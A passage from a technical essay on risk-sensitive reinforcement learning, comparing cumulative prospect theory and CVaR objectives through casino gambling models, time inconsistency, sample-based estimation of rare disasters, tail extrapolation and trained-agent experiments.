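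With the 1992 estimates, the same plan scores −0.28, and the agent needs more rounds to reach a win that is rare and large enough. Barberis showed that a gambler with nearly the same estimates, but both curvatures at 0.65, will enter a fair casino that allows at least 26 rounds. Hu, Obłój and Zhou (2021), in *When to Quit Gambling, if You Must!*, applied his condition to the exact 1992 estimates and found a minimum of 20 rounds. Over 20 rounds, the plan loses 1 point in half of episodes, breaks even in 41% and makes a profit in 9%. It wins 10 points or more in about 1.1% of episodes, but the agent gives that outcome a weight of 5.9%.

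The number of rounds a casino must allow before the gambler will enter depends on the gap between the weighting curves for gains and losses. When Hu and colleagues set the curvature to 0.69 for gains and 0.61 for losses, which distorts the probabilities of losses more, the gambler stayed out unless the casino allowed at least 39 rounds.

Designers who check each action separately for rare jackpots would therefore miss this one, because each bet in the casino wins or loses 1 point with equal probability. The jackpot comes entirely from the stopping rule.

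### Why the plan changes after a loss

The plan relies on the agent stopping if it loses the first toss. After that loss, the agent compares stopping at −1 with betting once more, which leads to 0 or −2. Ending at 0 has zero utility, so only the losses affect the score. The table shows their contributions with the 1992 estimates.

| When the agent compares the options | Probability of losing 2 | Its weight | Stop at −1 | Bet once more |
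|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the first toss | 1/4 | 0.29 | −1.02 | −1.22 |
| After losing the first toss | 1/2 | 0.45 | −2.25 | −1.88 |

Before the first toss, the agent prefers to stop after a loss, but once it has lost, it prefers to bet again, even though the coin, the stakes and the reference point are the same. When the agent made its plan, the 2-point loss was improbable, so the curve overweighted it. After the first loss, the probability of ending with a 2-point loss is one half, which the curve underweights.

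Economists call this time inconsistency, meaning that the best plan at one moment is no longer the best later, even though nothing unexpected has happened. A precommitted agent keeps to its original plan and stops. A naive agent continues, because it chooses the best plan at every step without foreseeing that it will change its mind again.

If the reference point stays at the starting total, the naive agent bets again at every level of loss as long as another round is available. Another even bet always looks better to the agent than stopping, because the curve gives the worse outcome less than half the weight and diminishing sensitivity makes losing another point matter less than winning one back. If the reference point moves to the current total instead, the agent continues only when about 20 or more rounds remain.

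Hu and colleagues calculated that in the five-round casino with Barberis's parameters, the precommitted gambler mostly continues after gains and stops after losses, while the naive gambler does almost the reverse. They also tried various parameters in a 20-round casino and found that a naive gambler who enters never stops while losing. Barberis had found the same general pattern over five rounds.

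Precommitment doesn't limit losses for every CPT agent, however. When Hu and colleagues set the utility exponent to 0.5 and the weighting curvature to 0.95, so that utility flattened quickly and the agent barely distorted probabilities, the agent's original plan was already to stop after gains and continue after losses. When the weighting is strong compared with the flattening of utility, the agent's first plan includes a stop-loss, which re-planning removes.

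### A naive agent that never stops

Ebert and Strack (2015), in *Until the Bitter End*, proved a more extreme result for naive agents that can make very small bets. They start with a single gamble in which the agent wins (1 − p)ε with probability p and otherwise loses pε, where ε is small. The gamble is fair for any p, and if p is small, the unlikely win is much larger than the likely loss.

When the stakes are small enough, the curvature of the utility function hardly matters. The agent's utility is nearly a straight line, except at the reference point, where the slope for losses is λ times the slope for gains. At that point, the agent accepts if

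$$w^+(p)\,(1-p) > \lambda\,w^-(1-p)\,p.$$

For p = 0.01, the 1992 curves and a λ of 2.25 give about 0.055 on the left side and 0.021 on the right side, so the agent accepts. Loss aversion has no effect away from the reference point. An agent that is already ahead accepts whenever w⁺(p) > p, and one that is behind accepts whenever w⁻(1 − p) < 1 − p.

Ebert and Strack's result needs two assumptions. The slopes of the utility function must be finite, and so must the largest ratio between the slopes on either side of a point, which they call λ. There must also be some probability p for which

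$$w^+(p) > \frac{\lambda p}{1-p+\lambda p} \qquad\text{and}\qquad w^-(1-p) < \frac{1-p}{1-p+\lambda p}.$$

The weighting has to be strong enough to overcome loss aversion. The Tversky-Kahneman and Prelec curves are infinitely steep at both ends, so they satisfy this condition for any finite loss-aversion coefficient λ. Ebert and Strack say the probability can be as high as 7.2% with Tversky and Kahneman's weighting function and a λ of 2.25. The 1992 power utility function violates the assumption about slopes because it is infinitely steep at the reference point, but Ebert and Strack treat it separately and get similar results.

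They then consider an agent whose wealth moves up and down continuously at random. The agent can recreate the gamble above by planning to stop after either a small fall or a much larger rise. If wealth falls to the lower limit, a precommitted agent stops, but a naive agent makes a new plan of the same kind, with a slightly lower limit, and continues. In Ebert and Strack's paraphrase, it always thinks, "If I lose just a little bit more, I will stop." The naive agent never stops, because an attractive plan exists at every level of wealth.

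This holds no matter how quickly the agent loses money on average. Over a small enough range, random movement matters much more than the average drift, so the agent can still build a gamble that is close to fair and very skewed. If wealth drifts downward at a steady rate and the game ends at zero, the agent is certain to go bankrupt. It would also never exercise an investment option that it could exercise today at a profit.

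The result requires a suitable gamble at every step. In Barberis's five-round casino, the agent needs time to build a skewed gamble from even bets, and it eventually runs out of rounds. Ebert and Strack show that this limit disappears if the casino offers bets on a single number in French roulette. Such a bet wins 35 points with probability 1/37 and otherwise loses 1, for an average loss of 0.027 points. An agent with the 1992 estimates and a reference point at its current total values the chance of winning at 2.18 and the chance of losing at −2.02, so even a single spin is attractive. They find that such an agent never stops, however many rounds the casino allows.

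They consider this an unrealistic prediction about people, and a sign of trouble for theories that combine probability weighting with naivety. The prediction is more worrying for a machine built to maximize the CPT formula afresh at every step, because the machine has no other goals that might make it leave.

A naive CVaR agent would immediately leave a fair or unfavorable game with a limited number of rounds. No stopping plan in such a game has a mean above the agent's current total, and CVaR is never higher than the mean, so stopping scores at least as well as continuing.

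### Agents that foresee their own changes, and games with bad odds

An agent might also know that it will want to change its plan but have no way to prevent this. Economists call such an agent sophisticated, and it chooses only plans that it expects to carry out. *General Stopping Behaviors of Naïve and Non-Committed Sophisticated Agents* (Huang, Nguyen-Huu and Zhou, 2019) describes a later result by Ebert and Strack in which a sophisticated agent never starts gambling. Suppose the agent plans to stop after a small fall or a large rise. Near the upper limit, continuing offers a likely small gain and an unlikely large loss. The curve exaggerates the chance of the loss, so the agent would quit before reaching the large gain that made the plan attractive. It doesn't start gambling because it foresees this.

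This result also requires strong assumptions. The weighting of rare large losses has to be arbitrarily strong, and the agent can use only plans with one upper and one lower limit. When Huang and colleagues relaxed the assumptions behind both extreme results, they found cases in which naive and sophisticated agents start and later stop at a sensible threshold. Their model has probability weighting but no reference point, so it isn't a full test of CPT.

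Hu and Zhou's 2026 study of unfavorable casinos considers only precommitted gamblers. The gambler tracks how far their total has fallen from its peak. They continue after a small fall, toss a biased coin to decide after a moderate one, and stop after a large one. When the odds are worse, they tolerate smaller falls, because staying longer costs more on average. In a fair casino with unlimited rounds, the best plan has an infinite CPT value for many parameter choices, but for a wide range of those choices the value is finite in an unfavorable casino.

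Hu and Zhou's gambler refuses to play when the odds are bad enough, but Ebert and Strack's agent gambles even then. Precommitment explains only part of this difference, because the models also differ in bet size. Hu and Zhou fix every bet at one dollar, while Ebert and Strack let the agent make its gambles as small as it likes, and even a precommitted agent finds a small enough gamble attractive.

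### Why CPT has no ordinary Bellman equation

Most reinforcement-learning methods use the Bellman equation instead of searching through complete plans. The equation sets the value of a situation equal to the next reward plus the average value of the situations that may follow. This works for averages because the average of several averages, each weighted by its probability, is the overall average. An agent can therefore find the best action in each situation without considering how it got there.

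With probability weighting, an agent can't calculate a prize's weight from the remaining steps alone, because the weight depends on the prize's probability over the whole episode. Suppose an agent wins a prize only if two independent events both happen, each with probability 0.1. At the start, the prize has probability 0.01 and weight 0.055. If the agent instead applies the weighting curve to each event separately, the prize's weight is 0.186 × 0.186, or 0.035.

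Barberis had to compare every possible plan by computer. With T rounds, there are 2^(T(T+1)/2) plans that depend only on the round and the current total, or about 33,000 for five rounds. When Hu and colleagues repeated this search, it took 27 hours for seven rounds, and they estimated 300 days for eight. Their method first finds the best distribution of final totals achievable in the casino, then finds a stopping rule that produces it. This took about seven hours for 50 rounds.

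The best policy may also have to be random. An agent that maximizes the mean never gains by choosing randomly between two policies, because the mixture can't have a higher mean than the better policy. A CPT agent can gain, because mixing changes the probabilities that the curve distorts. Hu and colleagues prove that if γ is below δ, as in the 1992 estimates, a gambler with a biased coin will enter a casino that allows only one round. The gambler uses the coin to bet so rarely that the probabilities of winning and losing both fall below the level at which a CPT agent starts to accept equal stakes.

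With the 1992 estimates, the best such policy bets in about one episode in 60,000. This raises the score by less than 0.0001, so it has little practical value. But in a two-round casino with a utility exponent of 0.9, curvatures of 0.5 and a λ of 1.25, Hu and colleagues found that randomizing improved the best score by 13%. Randomizing also makes testing harder, since a policy that rarely takes a dangerous action may never take it during testing.

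Lepel and Barakat show that optimal CPT policies may need to be random even when utility is linear, so this need comes from the probability weighting. The agent needs to remember only its accumulated reward, the current situation and the time step, because two histories that agree on all three leave it with the same possible futures. If a policy treats such histories differently, a random policy can choose each action as often as the original does on average across them, without changing the distribution of returns. *Path-Dependent and Randomized Strategies in Barberis' Casino Gambling Model* reports a similar link between betting history and coin tosses.

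If an agent applies a utility function to the return but uses true probabilities, adding the accumulated reward to its observations also restores an ordinary Bellman equation. This doesn't work for CPT, because the weight of each final total still depends on how likely that total was at the start. Lepel and Barakat therefore adjust the whole policy by following the gradient of its CPT value. They prove that their method converges to points where the gradient is zero, but the policies at these points may not be optimal.

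### Weighting the whole episode or every step

Designers can recover a step-by-step equation by switching to a nested objective, which applies the weighting again at every step. The calculation starts with the last decision and works backward, treating each decision's score as a known amount in the decision before it. Later choices then agree with earlier ones, but the agent may value rare events very differently than under the original objective.

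Suppose each step of a task has a 0.0001 probability of a disaster that ends the episode with a fixed loss, and nothing else happens. Over 1,000 steps, the true probability of disaster is 0.095. If w(p) is the weight for a single step, the nested weight over n steps is 1 − (1 − w(p))ⁿ. The table compares the nested weight with the weight from applying w once to the whole episode. It uses the Tversky-Kahneman curve for losses but no other part of CPT.

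| Steps | True probability of disaster | Curve, whole episode | Curve, nested | CVaR at level 0.05, whole episode | CVaR at level 0.05, nested |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.001 | 0.008 | 0.017 | 0.020 | 0.020 |
| 100 | 0.010 | 0.040 | 0.16 | 0.20 | 0.18 |
| 1,000 | 0.095 | 0.17 | 0.82 | 1 | 0.86 |
| 10,000 | 0.63 | 0.54 | 1.00 | 1 | 1.00 |

Over 1,000 steps, the curve gives the disaster a weight of 0.17 when applied once to the whole episode and 0.82 when nested. The nested weight is higher because the objective overweights the tiny risk at every step, and the excess accumulates. In the last row, disaster is likely, so applying the curve once underweights it, while the nested objective gives it a weight close to 1.

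The nested weight also depends on how finely the designers divide time. If each of the 1,000 steps is split into ten shorter steps, each with a tenth of the risk, the true probability of disaster doesn't change, but the nested weight rises from 0.82 to 0.97. It approaches 1 as the steps get shorter, because the weighting curve is infinitely steep at zero. Nested CVaR stays at about 0.86, because it never multiplies a probability by more than 20.

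Nesting exaggerates jackpots in the same way. If each step instead has a 0.0001 chance of a jackpot and all outcomes are gains, the 1992 curve gives the jackpot a weight of 0.18 when applied once to the whole episode and 0.97 when nested. An agent with the nested objective would wait for a prize it will probably never get. But nesting also stops the agent from building a lottery out of coin tosses. If the reference point is always the current total, the agent would refuse the last toss, so it also refuses the one before it, and so on back to the first.

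CVaR also compounds in more than one way. Gagne and Dayan (2021), in *Catastrophe, Compounding & Consistency in Choice*, distinguish three ways to apply it over a sequence, two of them time-consistent, and say that its effects can average out or multiply. In a hundred fair tosses for 1 point each, wins and losses largely cancel, so CVaR at level 0.05 over the whole episode is about −21. Nested CVaR, applied at each step, treats every toss as a certain loss and gives −100. The effects multiply when a disaster requires two events in a row, each with probability 0.05. The disaster's true probability is 0.0025, and whole-episode CVaR gives it a weight of 0.05. Nested CVaR multiplies each event's probability by 20, so it treats the disaster as certain.

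Nested CVaR is therefore much more cautious than whole-episode CVaR in both cases, but slightly less cautious in the 1,000-step disaster. Gagne and Dayan also link the time-consistent approaches to discounting later rewards. In the disaster task, nested CVaR multiplies the weight on a safe future by 0.998 at every step, much as a discount factor would.

*Reinforcement Learning Beyond Expectation* (Ramasubramanian, Niu and colleagues, 2021) uses a step-by-step CPT objective and proves that an iterative method for it converges. Two details limit what the paper shows about rare disasters. Its definition requires weighting functions with bounded slopes, but the Tversky-Kahneman and Prelec curves it gives as examples are infinitely steep at zero. Its equation also averages the values of the possible next situations using their true probabilities before applying CPT. The curve can then overweight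 a rare immediate cost, but not a rare move into a dangerous situation whose costs come later. A robot with a small chance of sliding onto a slope and then falling might therefore give the slide only its true probability.

### When a trained policy behaves like the naive agent

Lepel and Barakat's algorithm trains a policy to maximize the CPT value of the whole return, measured from the start of the episode. If the policy stays fixed after training, the agent acts as a precommitted one. After a loss, it takes the action it learned for that situation and doesn't compare plans again. In principle, it therefore avoids the naive agent's outcome, provided that it observes its running total and can tell +1 from −1 in the coin game. The evidence is mathematical, because the gambling studies calculate optimal plans and don't train agents.

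Some common designs reintroduce the re-planning. For example, a robot's planner may solve a new optimization problem at every step and carry out only the first action. Such a planner is a naive agent if it maximizes the CPT value of what remains. Further training can have the same effect if new episodes begin at the agent's current position, because the algorithm then uses probabilities measured from that position and may abandon the plan to stop.

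A stop-loss limit can also fail when designers divide a long deployment into short episodes. If each episode is one roulette spin, the trained agent accepts every time and loses about 270 points on average over 10,000 episodes. It never changes its plan within an episode, but no plan covers the total loss across episodes. A stop-loss rule limits losses only over the period for which the designers computed the return.

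Even a precommitted policy with a suitable episode limits only losses that build up gradually. The coin-tossing agent can stop at −1 because it passes through −1 before it reaches −2. If one action can cause a crash that loses 1,000 points, the agent can't stop at a smaller loss first. It has to avoid the action, and whether it does depends on the weights it gives to the crash and to the possible gains.

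## Estimating rare outcomes from samples

So far, every decision weight has come from a known probability. A learning agent has only the episodes it has run, so it must estimate the probability of a rare disaster from the number of those episodes in which one occurred, which may be zero.

### Sorting returns and weighting their ranks

Prashanth and colleagues estimate the CPT value by running n episodes and sorting the returns from worst to best. They assign each return a probability of 1/n. Among losses, the worst return gets the weight w⁻(1/n), the second worst gets w⁻(2/n) − w⁻(1/n), and so on up to the reference point. They weight gains the same way, starting from the best return and working down. The estimate needs no model of the environment, and it converges to the true CPT value as n grows.

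The 2015 formula for gains is shifted by one place, so it gives the second-best return the weight w⁺(1/n) and omits the best return. This makes no difference in the limit, but a jackpot that occurs only once in a batch would be left out of the estimate. *A Wasserstein distance approach for concentration of empirical risk estimates* (Prashanth and Bhat, 2019) gives a formula that restores the best return's weight.

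The number of episodes needed depends on how strongly w reacts to a small error in a probability. A function is Hölder continuous with exponent h if, for some constant H,

$$|w(p)-w(q)| \le H\,|p-q|^{h} \quad\text{for all } p \text{ and } q.$$

When h = 1, the slope of w is bounded and the function is called Lipschitz. Prashanth and colleagues prove that, if the utilities are bounded, the error is at most ε with high probability after a number of episodes of order 1/ε² for a Lipschitz curve and 1/ε^(2/h) for a Hölder one. For the Tversky-Kahneman curves, h equals the curvature parameter, which is 0.69 for losses and 0.61 for gains. Cutting the error tenfold takes 100 times as many episodes with a Lipschitz curve, about 790 times as many with the loss curve and about 1,900 times as many with the gain curve. The guarantee doesn't cover Prelec's curve, which isn't Hölder continuous for any positive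 h because it falls more slowly than every power of p near zero.

These rates describe the worst case. When returns take only a few values, the error in the weights depends on the slope of w at the cumulative probabilities that occur. This slope multiplies any small error in the estimated probability. For the loss curve, it is about 1 at a probability of 10%, 12 at 1 in 10,000 and 50 at 1 in a million. The steepness that makes an agent cautious about rare disasters therefore also makes their weights hard to estimate.

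CVaR is more stable than the CPT score. Prashanth and Bhat measure the distance between two return distributions as the area between their cumulative curves. If a batch misses a disaster that costs L and has probability p, but is otherwise accurate, this distance is pL. They prove that CVaR at level α changes by at most 1/α times the distance, or 20pL at level 0.05. The change in the CPT score has no such bound, because its ratio to the distance keeps growing as p shrinks. With linear utility and no loss aversion, missing the disaster changes the score by w⁻(p)L, which is 17pL when p is 1 in 10,000 and 72pL when p is one in a million.

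When returns have no known limit, Prashanth and Bhat's CPT estimator also replaces every return beyond a cutoff with zero. This helps bound the error, but if the cutoff is too low, a catastrophic loss counts as a return of zero.

### A disaster that most batches miss

Suppose an agent trains on batches of 1,000 episodes, and one policy has a disaster with probability 0.0001 per episode. The Tversky-Kahneman curve for losses gives this disaster a weight of 0.0017. About 90% of batches contain no disaster, so the estimated weight is zero. About 9% contain exactly one, which gives an estimate of w⁻(0.001) = 0.0084, almost five times too high. Averaged over all batches, the estimated weight is 0.0008, about half of what the objective specifies.

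| Episodes per batch | Batches with no disaster | Weight if it occurs once | Average weight | Average overweighting factor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 99% | 0.040 | 0.0004 | 4.0 |
| 1,000 | 90% | 0.0084 | 0.0008 | 8.3 |
| 10,000 | 37% | 0.0017 | 0.0015 | 14.7 |
| 100,000 | under 0.01% | 0.00035 | 0.0017 | 17.1 |
| Intended | | | 0.0017 | 17.3 |

The average is too low because the curve is concave near zero, so an overestimate of the probability adds less weight than an equal underestimate removes. For disasters much rarer than one per batch of n episodes, the average overweighting factor is close to n × w⁻(1/n), whatever the true probability. With 1,000 episodes the factor is 8.4, so a one-in-a-million disaster is weighted at 8.4 times its true probability on average, instead of the 72 times that the curve gives.

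The error can make the agent accept larger risks. In the earlier gamble between a small, likely gain and a loss with probability 0.0001, the CPT agent would accept a possible loss of at most 543 times the gain. If it used its average score over many batches of 1,000, the limit would rise to about 1,270 times the gain. The error is worse with a typical single batch, which contains no disaster and so makes the gamble look like a certain gain, however large the loss.

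Bigger batches reduce the bias, and Prashanth and colleagues increase the batch size during training so that the bias disappears in the limit. An ordinary average is unbiased at any batch size, so an agent that maximizes the mean doesn't need growing batches to remove bias, although its estimates are also noisy.

CVaR at level 0.05 averages the worst 50 of the 1,000 episodes, so each disaster in the batch gets a weight of 0.02. A batch contains 0.1 disasters on average, so the average weight is 0.002, which is exactly 20 times the true probability, as intended. But this estimate is as noisy as the CPT one. In both cases the standard deviation of the weight is slightly more than three times its average, because the weight depends on whether a disaster occurs in the batch.

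CVaR loses its advantage when the level is too low for the batch size. At level 0.0001, the disaster should fill the whole tail and get a weight of 1. In a batch of 1,000 episodes, however, the tail can be no smaller than the single worst episode. That episode is a disaster in about 9.5% of batches, so the disaster's average weight is about 0.095.

### People who learn odds by sampling

The students in Tversky and Kahneman's experiments read the probabilities on a screen. In experiments that Hertwig and colleagues published in 2004, people instead learned about gambles by drawing sample outcomes, and they chose as if they gave rare events too little weight. Later replications have generally found the same difference between choices based on described odds and choices based on sampled ones, though it tends to be smaller when people draw larger samples.

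Part of the explanation is arithmetic, as in the 1,000-episode example. Someone who draws ten times from a gamble with a 5% chance of a large loss has a 60% chance of never seeing the loss. The inverse-S curve can't correct for this because it gives zero weight to an outcome with an estimated probability of zero. The 1992 curve describes how people treat stated odds, but an agent built on it has to learn the odds from experience, and people treat rare events in opposite ways in these two situations.

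### Flattening the ends of the curve

Prashanth and colleagues get their faster rate if the slope of w is bounded. Lepel and Barakat need a stricter condition because their policy gradient uses w′, the derivative of w. Their guarantees require w′ to be Lipschitz, which means that the slope of w can't change faster than some fixed rate.

Their algorithm shows why an infinite slope is a problem. At each training step, it runs one batch of episodes to estimate the return distribution and another to calculate the gradient. If the second batch includes a disaster with a lower return than any in the first, the formula multiplies the extra loss by w′(0), which is infinite for the Tversky-Kahneman and Prelec curves.

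Lepel and Barakat's solution is to use only the middle of the curve. They choose a small cutoff c, discard the parts of the curve below c and above 1 − c, and stretch the rest to run from 0 to 1 again:

$$w_c(p)=\frac{w\big(c+(1-2c)\,p\big)-w(c)}{w(1-c)-w(c)}.$$

The new curve has a finite slope at zero. Since it is concave there, its overweighting factor rises towards that slope as p shrinks but never exceeds it. The cap is therefore

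$$w_c'(0)=\frac{(1-2c)\,w'(c)}{w(1-c)-w(c)}.$$

For the loss curve with c = 0.001, w′(c) is 5.74, w(c) is 0.008 and w(1 − c) is 0.988. The cap is 0.998 × 5.74 / 0.980, or about 5.9.

| True probability of the disaster | Original curve | Flattened, c = 0.001 | CVaR at level 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 4.0 | 3.4 | 20 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 8.4 | 5.2 | 20 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 17 | 5.8 | 20 |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 72 | 5.9 | 20 |

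*Overweighting factor for the worst loss.*

Flattening the curve barely changes the weight of a 1% disaster, but it removes most of the extra caution about the rarest disasters. The original curve gives more weight than CVaR at level 0.05 to disasters rarer than about 1 in 16,000. The flattened curve never gives a disaster more weight than CVaR does. For a one-in-a-million disaster, flattening raises the largest loss the CPT agent will risk from 20,100 to about 350,000 times the gain. The agent is still more cautious than one that maximizes the mean, which will risk up to 999,999 times the gain.

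The same change makes the agent much less attracted to rare jackpots. With the same cutoff, the cap for gains is about 8.9, so an equally rare jackpot never gets more than about 1.5 times the disaster's weight. That isn't enough to overcome a loss aversion of 2.25, so the agent refuses equal stakes at every probability. In the earlier gamble with a 1% chance of losing 100, the agent with the original curves accepts a one-in-a-million jackpot of 93,000. With the flattened curves, it requires about 3 million, more than the 1 million a mean-maximizing agent would require.

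A designer can restore the original caution by lowering the cutoff c, but Lepel and Barakat's guarantee for estimating the return distribution then requires many more episodes. Each tenfold reduction in c roughly doubles the cap and makes the slope change about 20 times faster near the ends. The required number of episodes grows with the square of that rate, so it rises about 400-fold. Restoring a factor of 72 would take a cutoff of about 1 in 3 million and more than a billion times as many episodes as c = 0.001. Training may work with far fewer episodes than the guarantee requires. Lepel and Barakat leave the unflattened curves to future work.

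### Simulating disasters more often

Importance sampling makes rare events common in a simulator and then corrects for the change. If a designer raises the chance of the disaster from 0.0001 to 0.1, a batch of 1,000 episodes contains about 100 disasters, and each one counts for a thousandth of an episode. The estimated probability is usually within about 10% of the true one, and the estimated CPT weight within about 7%.

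Importance sampling only works if the designer has a simulator and knows how to make the disaster more likely. Davar, Godin and Garrido (2024) note in *Catastrophic-risk-aware reinforcement learning with extreme-value-theory-based policy gradients* that designers may not know how to do this in complex systems, such as a large portfolio of exotic options. The correction also uses the disaster's true probability under the policy, or at least the probabilities of the events that lead to it. If the simulator's probabilities are wrong, the estimate will be precise but wrong, and importance sampling can't find a risk that the designers left out of the simulator.

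### Extrapolating from smaller losses

Davar and colleagues instead use extreme value theory, the branch of statistics concerned with very large or very small values. Its relevant result is that, for a wide class of distributions, the amounts by which losses exceed a high threshold approximately follow a generalized Pareto distribution. This distribution has a scale σ and a shape ξ, and a larger ξ means a heavier tail. An agent can fit it to moderately large losses and use the fit to estimate the extreme ones.

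If a share s of losses exceeds the threshold u, and ξ is below 1 and not zero, the average loss in the worst α share is approximately

$$u+\frac{\sigma}{1-\xi}\left(1+\frac{(s/\alpha)^{\xi}-1}{\xi}\right).$$

Suppose 200 of 2,000 episodes lose more than 10, and the fitted scale is 5 and the fitted shape ξ is 0.4. At level 0.002, the formula gives an average loss of 97. This estimate draws on all 200 episodes, while the usual one would average only the four worst. But the answer depends heavily on ξ, and a value of 0.5 would raise it to 141.

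Davar and colleagues first tested the method on a problem with a known answer. The policy had a single parameter, and the agent minimized CVaR at level 0.002 with 2,000 simulated costs per training step. Over 50 runs for each of three tail shapes, the extreme-value method approached the best parameter faster than ordinary averaging, and its advantage was larger for heavier tails. The test suited the method because the costs came from a generalized Pareto distribution, so their tail had exactly the form the method assumes.

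Their second, more realistic test involved a financial institution that had sold an option and could reduce its risk by trading once a week for 26 weeks. The agent had to learn what share of one kind of risk to remove, with CVaR at level 0.001 as its objective. The researchers simulated a million price paths for each of several candidate shares and estimated that the best share was about 60%. They then trained agents 100 times with 1,000 paths per step and 100 times with 10,000. The extreme-value method had clearly lower errors, especially with 1,000 paths, where the tail holds about one path. Neither method converged to the best share, because both are biased when the number of paths is limited.

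This version needs a separate set of simulations for every policy parameter, which rules out large neural networks. *Deep catastrophic-risk-aware reinforcement learning*, from October 2026, removes this limit by calculating the gradient for all parameters at once. Its agent is a network with four hidden layers that adjusts a hedge daily for 63 days in a market where the share price occasionally jumps. One network was trained on the extreme-value estimate of CVaR at level 0.001 and another on the ordinary estimate.

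| Hedging loss | Ordinary estimate | Extreme-value estimate |
|---|---|---|
| 100,000 typical paths, mean | −1.31 | −1.31 |
| 100,000 typical paths, 95th percentile | 6.23 | 6.11 |
| 3,000 extreme paths, mean | 17.49 | 10.03 |
| 3,000 extreme paths, 95th percentile | 49.22 | 35.46 |
| 3,000 extreme paths, largest | 114.27 | 84.36 |

On the extreme paths, where the option's payout was in its highest 0.1%, the extreme-value network lost much less, whether the networks trained on 50,000 or 400,000 paths. The researchers warn that this doesn't demonstrate an equal reduction in overall risk. In a separate comparison of four training runs, the extreme-value networks improved faster at first, but after about 20 of the 50 passes through the data, both kinds of network had similar CVaR on validation data. The method thus changed the network's behavior in one kind of extreme market without clearly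 improving CVaR, which the network was trained to minimize.

The fitted tail must also have the right form. The 2026 method restricts ξ to values from 0 to just under 0.5, so it can't represent the heavier tails (ξ = 0.6 and 0.8) on which the 2024 method had its largest advantage. Both methods test the fit at several thresholds and use the ordinary estimate if none is acceptable, but a small sample can pass this test even when the true tail has a different form.

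Both papers estimate CVaR, but a designer could also apply a CPT curve to the fitted tail. With the 1992 estimates, the resulting score is finite only if ξ is below 0.78 for losses and 0.69 for gains.

Extrapolation works best when a catastrophe is a larger version of losses the agent has already seen, as in hedging, where losses grow with the size of the price move. The delivery vehicle's crash route has no outcomes between an ordinary trip and a crash, so a tail fitted to a batch without crashes gives no information about the crash. The designer would have to record near misses, such as hard braking or a small gap to the next car, and use them to estimate the chance of a crash.

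## What trained agents have done

CPT agents have been studied much more in theory than in experiments, and most of the experiments include no rare disaster. Markowitz, Chau and Wang (2021) made an early direct comparison of CPT with CVaR in *Deep CPT-RL*, training a simulated robot to cross a crowd.

### A robot among pedestrians

The robot had to reach a goal 10 metres away while ten pedestrians walked around without seeing it. It earned up to 1 point for covering the distance and lost 0.02 points per time step. An episode ended when the robot reached the goal, hit a pedestrian or ran out of time. A collision had no separate penalty, so the robot lost only the points it could still have earned for progress.

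The researchers first trained a neural network to maximize the mean return. They then reset its last layer and retrained only that layer for 1,500 updates, producing three agents trained to maximize the mean, the CPT value or CVaR. They set the CVaR level at 0.25 instead of the usual 0.05 so that CVaR would cover more of the distribution. All three agents used the same amount of data and the same retraining method. Each then made 5,000 test runs with ten pedestrians and 5,000 with 11 to 15, more than in any training run.

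| Pedestrians | Objective | Reached the goal | Average distance covered | Mean return | 1% quantile of return |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | Mean | 29.4% | 6.2 | 0.418 | −0.172 |
| 10 | CPT | 34.3% | 6.6 | 0.432 | −0.085 |
| 10 | CVaR at level 0.25 | 2.8% | 4.4 | 0.262 | −0.029 |
| 11–15 | Mean | 18.8% | 5.4 | 0.358 | −0.066 |
| 11–15 | CPT | 24.0% | 5.9 | 0.375 | −0.123 |
| 11–15 | CVaR at level 0.25 | 1.8% | 3.8 | 0.239 | −0.020 |

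With ten pedestrians, the CPT agent beat the mean-trained agent on every measure in the table. It moved towards the goal a little more slowly and got further before a collision. The CVaR agent had the best 1% quantile but almost never reached the goal. In the larger crowd, the CPT agent still reached the goal more often than the mean-trained agent, but its 1% quantile was worse. Markowitz and colleagues write that the differences between these two agents persisted in the harder tests, but this is true only of the averages, not the 1% quantile.

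The 1% quantile doesn't measure collisions, though. A robot that hits someone on its first step ends with a return of about zero, and all six quantiles in the table are below zero. The worst returns must therefore come from runs in which the robot spent a long time making little progress. The mean-trained agent's quantile improved from −0.172 to −0.066 when the crowd grew, probably because the robot tends to collide sooner in a denser crowd, which leaves less time for the time penalty to build up.

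The reward scheme may also explain the CVaR agent's behavior. CVaR optimizes only an agent's lowest returns, and a collision in this task didn't give a particularly low return because it stopped the time penalty, so the agent had little incentive to avoid one. Its runs were on average the shortest of the three agents'.

### Why the CPT robot did better

Even the CPT agent failed to reach the goal in about two runs out of three, so failure was the usual outcome, not a rare one. If we treat failure as a single loss, the inverse-S curve underweights it. Markowitz and colleagues mainly credit the utility function, which heavily penalizes returns just below the reference point and adds slightly less for the best ones. They write that the weighting "may have played a small role", but they didn't train an agent with the utility function alone to check, and they give no parameter values for their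 weighting curve.

The reference point probably mattered as well, because it moved with the robot's progress. If the robot covers a share s of the distance in T time steps, its return is s − 0.02T. The researchers set the reference point at 0.5 − 0.3s, so the distance between the two is

$$(s - 0.02\,T) - (0.5 - 0.3\,s) = 1.3\,s - 0.02\,T - 0.5.$$

They did this so that the agent wouldn't gain from running into a pedestrian quickly. But the change also makes progress worth 30% more relative to time than it is for the mean-trained agent. That would favor a slower robot that gets further, even without a weighting curve or a curved utility function, and the CPT agent behaved this way.

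The CPT agent also had a higher mean return than the agent trained to maximize it, by 0.014 points with a standard error of 0.003 on each mean, so the retraining had not found the best policy for the mean. Other differences of this size may also reflect how well each retraining went, and the researchers report results for only one agent per objective. They give standard errors for the means but not for the 1% quantiles, each of which depends on about 50 of the 5,000 runs.

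Markowitz and others published a successor method in 2023. According to Lepel and Barakat, it is inspired by CPT but applies the weighting to the ranks of the raw returns, without first splitting them into gains and losses. Results from that method would therefore not necessarily apply to the standard CPT value.

### A curve that works backwards

Dabney, Ostrovski and colleagues (2018), in *Implicit Quantile Networks for Distributional Reinforcement Learning*, tested an inverse-S curve on Atari video games. Their agent underweights both tails because of how the researchers put the curve into the calculation.

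The researchers' neural network learns a distribution of returns for each action. Given the game screen and a level τ between 0 and 1, it estimates the τ quantile of the return. To score an action, the agent draws 32 levels at random and averages the quantiles at those levels, which approximates the mean return. To make the agent sensitive to risk, the researchers pass each level through a function g before the network estimates the quantile. For CVaR at level 0.1, they use g(τ) = 0.1τ, so the agent averages only quantiles from the worst tenth of the distribution.

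The human-like weighting, called CPW, uses the Tversky-Kahneman formula with a parameter of 0.71. It maps a sampled quantile level of 0.01 to 0.036, so the worst 3.6% of outcomes receive only 1% of the samples. CPT would instead overweight the worst outcomes, giving the worst 1% of them 3.6% of the weight.

The mistake is easy to make because the paper gives two formulas for the distorted average and treats them as equal. With q_τ for the τ quantile, they are

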